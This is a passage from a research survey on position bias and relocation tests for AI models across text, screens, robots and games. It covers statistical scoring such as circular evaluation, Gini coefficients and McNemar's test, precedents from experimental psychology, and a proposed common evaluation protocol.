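| Maze agent | Yes, in at least eleven channels | Edits redirect the mouse, best near the route to the corner |
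| CoinRun agent | Apparently not in the layer tested | No direct test |
| π0.5 | Yes, for most objects | Blocking the direct pathway more than doubles reaches |
| π0 | Little sign of it | Blocking either pathway produces no counted reaches |
| Reward models | Depends on the model | Removing position directions evens out accuracy in some |

An attention map shows which parts of the input a network draws on, but not what effect they have. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0.5's direct pathway, reaches more than doubled, while the action tokens' attention to the target rose by only about 4% in the median episode. From the attention maps alone, one would have expected the arm to behave much as before.

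A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could read the target's identity from a policy's activations while its arm reached for something else. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that the probe can't detect. This is the main problem with the claim that the CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin.

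Only an intervention can show that a part of the network affects behaviour, but the intervention may create a state that never occurs in normal use. Mini and colleagues chose the size of their single-point edit because it worked well, so the edit shows what the channel can do, but not how strongly it normally acts. Their replacement test is better in this respect because the inserted values came from real mazes, and the mazes with matching cheese served as a control.

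Two other results make it unlikely that π0.5's drop from 29 reaches to none came from general damage to the network, which blocking a pathway could cause. With the grounding pathway blocked, the arm still reached the target in 213 of 250 episodes when the objects were in their usual places, so it could still move competently. Blocking the direct pathway made the arm better at finding moved objects, which general damage would be very unlikely to do.

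An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Subtracting the top-right vector didn't change the mouse's attraction to the corner, but the vector may still be related to the corner. The network could represent the corner in several places, as it does the cheese, and if only one is changed, the others may still control the mouse's behavior.

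## How to standardize relocation tests

π0 coped fairly well with changed layouts on LIBERO-Plus and failed completely on LIBERO-PRO's swaps, partly because the two benchmarks change different things. Tests on text, screens and games differ even more, down to the scores they report. A common procedure would make such results easier to compare, and psychologists worked out parts of one long before anyone tested a neural network.

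### Precedents from psychology and farming

In a typical animal experiment, two pictures appear side by side and the animal gets food for choosing the correct one. If the correct picture is usually on the left, an animal that always goes left will seem to have learned something about the pictures. Random placement helps, but some sessions have only ten trials, and short random sequences often contain patterns. Suppose the correct side is left, right, right, right, left, right, left, left, left, right. An animal that starts on the left and alternates is correct eight times out of ten, which is above the 70% that many experimenters accept as evidence of learning.

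Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, therefore set five criteria for ten-trial sequences. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, give them for sessions of any length $n$:

1. Each side is correct in exactly $n/2$ trials.
2. Neither side is correct more than three times in a row.
3. Each side is correct at least $n/5$ times in each half of the session.
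4. The correct side changes at most $n/2$ times.
5. An animal that switches sides after every trial, or after every second trial, scores close to 50%.

Every added criterion also makes the sequence more predictable, the weakness Bar-Hillel and Attali found in hand-balanced exam keys. Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, simulated a decision-maker that ignores the pictures and prefers whichever side has recently been rewarded. In most settings, it chose the same side in long runs more often when the sequence never had more than three repeats than when the sequence was fully random. They imposed only the limit on repeats and simulated only one kind of decision-maker, so their result is a reason for caution about Gellermann's approach but doesn't refute it.

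The order of test items matters less for an AI model that has finished training, because it doesn't learn from one item to the next if each starts a new conversation. Testers only need to use each position equally often and let a program shuffle the order. Gellermann's problem arises again when the prompt contains solved examples or when an agent keeps notes between tasks.

Psychologists also use Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* (Richardson, 2018) describes an early use by the French agronomist Cretté de Palluel, who fed four breeds of sheep on four diets in the 1780s. Each month he slaughtered four sheep, each of a different breed and on a different diet, so neither the month nor the breed could distort the comparison of diets.

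In a Latin square for a multiple-choice test, each row can be one presentation of the question and each column an answer slot. The simplest square rotates the options: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Each option appears in each slot once, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders. If a wrong option is especially tempting next to the right one, rotation will hardly vary whether the two are adjacent. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* addresses the same problem in experiments where people go through several conditions in sequence.

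Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance both the position of each treatment and which treatment comes directly before it. An even number of treatments needs as many orders as there are treatments, and an odd number needs twice as many. For four options, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB place each option directly after every other option exactly once, and the test takes no longer than one with simple rotation.

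Richardson also describes a 1941 objection to simple rotation. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson criticized a study of spelling tests in which all groups of pupils went through the word lists in the same cycle. Following the statistician Ronald Fisher, he wanted researchers to pick the square at random, so that no accidental regularity in the cycle could coincide with a pattern in the material. AI testers can easily do this by randomly assigning the letters A to D to the options for each question before applying the square.

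*MMBench* (2023), a benchmark for models that accept images, turned rotation into a scoring rule called circular evaluation. The tester asks each question once for each rotation of its options, and the model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time. A model that always chooses A scores zero, and the expected score from random guessing among four options drops from 25% to 0.4%. Researchers still use the rule, for example in *Learning from Another Angle* (2026).

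### What the scores measure and miss

Circular evaluation penalizes every inconsistency, whether or not position causes it. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each rotation correctly will get all four rotations of a four-option question right only 66% of the time. With seven options, it will get all seven right 48% of the time. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of how well models understand Japanese comics, has some questions with up to seven options, so it adds a second score for questions with more than four. This score gives credit if the correct answer is the sole most common one across the rotations. It is less strict, but it can miss a position bias that changes only a minority of the answers.

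*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compares three ways of scoring the same models. The table gives percentages for the largest and smallest of the three GPT-5 models the paper tested.

| Model and benchmark | Usual order | Average over rotations | Right in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMSI | 41.86 | 41.37 | 26.14 |
| GPT-5, SITE | 80.09 | 78.30 | 72.43 |
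| GPT-5, CoreCognition | 86.60 | 87.88 | 83.42 |
| GPT-5-nano, MMSI | 31.29 | 29.20 | 9.76 |
| GPT-5-nano, SITE | 71.02 | 61.51 | 47.96 |

Rotating the options on MMSI hardly changed GPT-5's average score, but the model got far fewer questions right in every rotation than in a single one. Position bias could explain this gap, but so could random guessing on hard questions. To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask each question in one fixed order as many times as there are rotations, and count the questions answered correctly every time. Only the difference between that count and the number answered correctly in every rotation would be due to order.

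The averages also give too much weight to questions with more options, because a question with six options is counted six times and a question with two options twice. According to the study, this is why the average over rotations is sometimes higher than the score in the usual order. Averaging within each question first, and then across questions, gives every question the same weight.

The gap between the best and worst position is simpler. If $a_k$ is the accuracy with the target at position $k$, it is

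$$\Delta=\max_k a_k-\min_k a_k .$$

Li and colleagues test language models using the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across positions. This gap doesn't show where the wrong answers went, and the part due to chance grows with the number of positions. If a model is right 70% of the time at every position and a tester uses 100 different items at each, the gap averages about 9 points with four positions and about 14 with ten. Gaps from tests with different numbers of positions or items can therefore be compared only if the testers also report the gap expected by chance.

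Accuracy maps keep the detail that the gap throws away, but they are hard to compare by eye. In ScreenHaystack, Li and colleagues (the group that tested models on screens) summarize each map with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If $z_i$ is the error rate in cell $i$, $\bar z$ is the average error rate and $N$ is the number of cells,

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|z_i-z_j|}{2N^2\,\bar z}.$$

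A coefficient of 0 means that errors are equally common in every cell, and one near 1 means that almost all of them occur in a few cells. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 0.306 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.538, but part of that difference comes from chance, because rare errors are spread unevenly over the cells even when position has no effect. With 30 probes per cell and no effect of position, a model with UI-TARS's overall error rate would score about 0.17, and one with Qwen's much lower error rate would score about 0.35. Both models are well above those levels, by 0.14 and 0.19, and the gap between these two figures is much smaller than the gap between the raw coefficients.

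Scores for blind zones also depend on how the tester draws the zones. Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate on targets outside its blind zones than inside them, by 16.1 points with a grid of 40 by 40 cells, 12.2 with 50 by 50 and 12.4 with 60 by 60. The difference rose to 19.1 points when the zones covered the worst 10% of cells instead of the worst 20%, and fell to 11.3 when they covered the worst 30%. The weakness appears in every version, but a standard would have to fix the grid and the share of cells in advance so that testers couldn't choose whichever settings gave the largest difference.

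A relocation test can also compare each item with itself, before and after the move. If $b$ of $N$ items go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{b+c}{N},\qquad \text{net change}=\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

Wang and colleagues report both the net change in accuracy and the flip rate in GUI-Perturbed. Net change, which is positive when accuracy falls, misses losses that are offset by gains elsewhere. The flip rate includes those losses, but it also counts answers that would have changed on a second attempt at the unchanged task.

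The last score is the rate of return to the training place, which is the share of moved items for which the model chooses the old location. It is the only one of these scores that measures this behaviour. The model will sometimes choose the old location by chance, especially when there are few options, so the score needs a baseline. In a four-option test, the baseline can be the average of the rates at which the model chooses each of the other two wrong positions.

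### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 400 four-option questions and suspects that the right answer was usually A in a model's training data. The tester asks every question once with the right answer at A and once with it at B, C or D. Accuracy falls from 80% (320 right answers) to 70% (280).

| | Right after the move | Wrong after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the move | 250 | 70 |
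| Wrong before the move | 30 | 50 |

The net change is $(70-30)/400$, or 10 percentage points, and the flip rate is $(70+30)/400$, or 25%. To check whether the drop could be chance, the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 100 questions whose outcome changed. If the move made no difference to accuracy, losses and gains should be about equally common. The statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(70-30)^2}{100}=16 .$$

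Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and values of 16 or more less than once in 10,000 times. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 15.2 here. When fewer than 25 items change, they calculate the exact probability instead, because the approximation is unreliable for small numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the net change is about 5 to 15 points, so the drop is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

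Now suppose the model had lost 50 questions and gained 50. The flip rate would still be 25%, but the net change and McNemar's statistic would both be zero. Those zeros don't show that the model ignores position, because its average accuracy could have changed by up to about 5 points in either direction without the test detecting it, and its answers to a quarter of the questions might depend on position.

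A repeat run without any relocation would help settle this. If repeating the original questions also flips about 100 answers, the model is inconsistent, and there is no sign that moving the answers had an effect. If the repeat flips only 10, most of the 100 flips come from the move. The tester can apply McNemar's test again, this time to compare the number of questions that flipped only after the move with the number that flipped only in the repeat.

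None of these figures shows where the 120 wrong answers went in the first case. Suppose the model chose A for 50 of them and each of the other two wrong slots for 20, and gave no usable answer for the remaining 30. The rate of return is $50/400$, or 12.5%, compared with 5% for each of the other two wrong slots. This difference of 7.5 percentage points is evidence that the model favours A, although it could be a standing preference instead of a habit learned from the data.

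One complication is that testers usually run many comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. Wang and colleagues made 12 for each type of change. If a change had no effect, one would expect 0.6 false alarms in 12 tests at the 5% level. Zooming out produced nine significant results, too many to plausibly be chance, while new styling and shuffled buttons produced one, which could easily be a false alarm.

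Test items also often come in groups. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 episodes in each part of their robot tests, but each part had only ten tasks, with 50 starting states per task. When the target was the milk, π0.5 never reached it in 50 episodes, while the same policy with their repair reached it in 46. With differences this large between conditions in a single task, the results depend heavily on which ten tasks are in the test. McNemar's test treats the 500 episodes as independent, so it would overstate how certain the result is for other objects. It is safer to calculate a result for each task and base the confidence interval on the variation between tasks.

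### One protocol for text, screens, robots and games

The test should include the training place, as a reference, and several new places at different distances from it. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved each of three objects to six new places and left the old places empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the moved target.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20 to 30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
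|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

π0.5 would have scored perfectly on a test with only short moves, and the other three policies would have looked almost the same on a test with only long moves. The first two columns each come from 40 episodes, so small differences there mean little, but the general pattern is clear.

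A standard relocation test should also specify what is left at the target's old place. If the place is empty, a model that goes there can't have confused the target with another object. A decoy shows whether the model still goes to the old place when there is something there to find, click or pick up. Swapping the target with another object keeps the scene's contents the same, but it can put the target in a place the model has learned from another task. The two kinds of robot test so far used different tasks and distances, so comparing them can't show how much a decoy changes the results. Testing the same items with the old place empty and then with a decoy there would show this. Tests that remove the target, like those of Zhou and colleagues, need a separate score.

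The task should stay equally hard after the move. Li and colleagues (ScreenHaystack) tried a range of icon sizes on one model and chose a size at which it neither failed nor succeeded almost everywhere. They used smaller icons for Qwen3-VL-8B. Adjusting the size to each model makes its weak regions easier to see, but the models' average scores are then no longer comparable. A standard test could use the same set of sizes for every model and report the map for each size.

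For robots and games, the tester also has to confirm that the moved target is reachable. A scripted player or a policy trained on random placements can be used to check this. If neither succeeds at a position, the tester should exclude that position or report it separately.

Three controls help interpret the result. The first is a shift of similar size within the same kind of region, as in the wrap-around shifts on screens. It shows how much the move lowers accuracy when the new place is no more unusual than the old one. The second is the repeat run. Li and colleagues set their language models to give the most probable answer each time, and a repeat may change almost nothing for such models. For them, a harmless rewording of the instruction better measures how easily the answers change. The third is a position-only baseline or, in games, an invisible target.

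The tester then sorts every moved item into exactly one of four outcomes: the model went to the target, went to the training place, went elsewhere, or took no competent action. The shares of the four outcomes always add up to 100%.

| | Text | Screens | Robots | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Slot or document number | Point on the screen | Centimetres on the table | Square in a maze or point in a level |
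| What the tester records | The option chosen or document used | Where the click lands | What the gripper first closes on or touches | Which place the agent reaches first |
| No competent action | No usable answer | No usable coordinates | The arm never reaches for anything | The agent dies or gets stuck |
| Can the old place be empty? | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Langosco and colleagues already counted capability failures separately from goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. However, they counted capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralization on levels with moved coins, so the two rates come from different runs. A four-outcome scheme would take both rates from the levels with moved coins. A separate run on ordinary levels would show how often the agent fails even when the coin hasn't moved.

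Zhang and colleagues' robot tests come closest to the full scheme. The gripper's first close, or its first contact in tasks such as opening a drawer, is a good sign of where the arm was heading, but it doesn't show whether the robot completed the task. With targets moved 20 to 30 cm, π0.5 completed 57.5% of the tasks but reached the target first in only 55% of the episodes, so in at least one episode it must have closed on something else, or on nothing, and then corrected itself. Reports should therefore include task success alongside the four outcomes, not as a replacement for the first.

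Testers need to define the boundaries between outcomes before the test starts. A tester who counts only exact hits will score a click that misses a small button by a few pixels as "elsewhere", even though the model clearly found the button. Testers could draw equal margins around the target and its old place, then check whether the conclusions change with the size of the margins. The target has to move far enough that the margins don't overlap. This rules out very short moves, but in those a return to the old place and a slightly inaccurate reach for the new one look the same anyway.

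The fourth outcome includes both silence and replies that the target isn't visible. For a computer-use agent, such a reply may be a better failure than clicking the wrong button, since reporting a missing button does no harm. The same is true of a robot arm that stops when it can't find the bottle. Testers could count deliberate refusals separately within this outcome.

When a finished model's training data are private, "training place" has to mean the place where such targets usually are. A tester can estimate it from similar public data, and should fix the estimate before looking at the model's errors. If the tester chooses the place afterwards because many wrong answers landed there, almost any cluster of errors will look like a return to the training place.

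Testers should then report the results separately for each position, with the number of items, all four outcomes and a confidence interval. They can add an average over positions, but readers can't work out the results for each position from it. The following table separates the steps with a track record from the new proposals.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Using each position equally often | Established in psychology and in some multiple-choice tests |
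| Rotating the options | Established for multiple choice |
| Balancing which option follows which | Established in psychology, proposed for AI tests |
| Several distances | In use for robots |
| Empty and filled old places for the same items | Proposed |
| Choosing a target size in advance | In use for screens |
| Shift within the same region | In use for screens, proposed elsewhere |
| Repeat run without relocation | In use for language models as judges, proposed elsewhere |
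| Position-only baseline | Established in dataset audits |
| McNemar's test on paired items | Established in statistics, in use for screens |
| Four outcomes for every moved item | Partly in use for robots and games, proposed as a common scheme |
| Results for each position | In use for text and screens |

The protocol measures how often a model returns to a place, but not why it does. Experimenters who can train two copies of a model, with the targets in different places for each copy, should therefore run the protocol on both.

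### Objections and replies

Moving a target can produce a layout that nobody would meet in practice. A model might then fail on a page with the search box at the bottom because the page looks broken, not because the model relies on the box being at the top. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by reviewing all their test pages by hand. They kept an item only if, in all four versions of the page, the marked target was correct, the text and surroundings were realistic, the page wasn't extremely odd and the instruction matched only one element. Zhou and colleagues required that objects stay in physically plausible positions.

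Such filters make the test fairer, but they may also remove the most informative moves. Shifting the target within its usual region is a useful second safeguard, because it can disturb the layout about as much as moving the target elsewhere. If accuracy falls only when the target leaves that region, the strangeness of the page is unlikely to explain the drop. People could also take the same test. If they find the moved button easily, the layout is probably acceptable.

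Position is often informative, so a relocation test shouldn't penalize every use of it. Web designers put the logo at the top left because visitors look for it there, and a person who wants milk opens the fridge first. A model that ignored such conventions would be slower and, when the image is unclear, less accurate. The test should use clearly visible targets and instructions that fit only one of them. Convention can then guide where the model looks first, but it shouldn't override what the model finds. When the agent has to search, a tester could let it visit the usual place and count a return only if it stops there or acts on the wrong object.

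How much a failure at unusual places matters also depends on how often targets are there. If $w_k$ is the share of targets at position $k$ in actual use, expected accuracy is

$$\sum_k w_k\,a_k .$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time at the usual place and 60% elsewhere. If 90% of real targets are at the usual place, its expected accuracy is 91.5%. If a redesign leaves only half of them there, its expected accuracy falls to 77.5%. The separate accuracies are more useful than this weighted average unless the reader knows where the targets will be. If a single mistake would be very serious, accuracy at the worst position matters more than any average.

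The amount of computation needed is a serious limit. ScreenHaystack needed 48,000 probes per model, and *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* left out one part of the SITE benchmark because rotating the options in so many questions would have taken too long. MMBench saves time by dropping a question after the first wrong answer. If a model has an independent 70% chance of being right in each rotation, this cuts the average from four attempts per question to about 2.5. But it makes the accuracy for each position unreliable, because later rotations include only questions the model has already answered correctly.

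Testers can keep this information with fewer runs by asking each question only twice, once with the target in the usual place and once in a randomly assigned new place, so that different questions cover different places. With a flip rate of 25%, about 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an overall net change of 10 points, and about 800 give the same chance of detecting a change of 5 points. Testing each new place separately would take that many questions per place, so a tester who can run only a limited number of questions should choose a few well-separated places instead of a fine grid.

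Robot tests are slower, especially on real arms. With 50 episodes and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Fifty episodes are enough to detect a complete collapse, such as π0's fall to zero after swaps, but not to rank two policies a few points apart.

Developers may also train their models on the test, which would be cheating on most benchmarks. Here, training on moved targets is also the natural way to fix the shortcut, and a developer who spreads the targets over the whole table has improved the robot. But if the test always uses the same few new places, a model can learn those too, and its score becomes misleading. Testers can prevent this by publishing the program that generates the moves and drawing fresh positions for each evaluation. They can also keep some objects, layouts or kinds of move out of the public version.

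Training a model on the kinds of change used in a test doesn't always raise its score. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2% after Wang and colleagues' largest retraining. The altered examples lowered its accuracy more on the kinds of change it had trained on than on others, which suggests that it had learned peculiarities of the altered pages instead of becoming less sensitive to scale. This is weak reassurance that developers can't raise scores this way, because a determined developer could use a better training method.

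The hardest objection to standardizing relocation tests is that they have no common unit of distance. Nobody can say whether moving an answer from A to C is a larger change than moving a bottle 20 cm. Within one medium, a tester can report distance in natural units and in multiples of the target's size. Across media, a better candidate is how much less often the target appeared in the new place than in the old one in the training data. If 40% of right answers were at A and 10% at D, the right answer was four times as rare at D. The figure is also four for moving a button from a screen region that had 40% of the buttons to one of the same size that had 10%.

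Measuring a move by the rarity of the new position requires knowing or estimating where the targets were in training, which for private data means relying on similar public data. The measure also fails when the target never moved in training, as in CoinRun, because every other position is infinitely rarer than the old one. Moving a bottle 7 cm and moving it 35 cm would then count as equally large changes, although in Singh and Kanjilal's tests π0.5 coped well with the 7 cm move and always failed after the 35 cm move. Testers would have to report both physical distance and rarity, and compare different media only by the pattern of outcomes. They can say that two systems both return to the old position for half of all moved items, but they cannot yet say that one is more robust because its targets moved farther.
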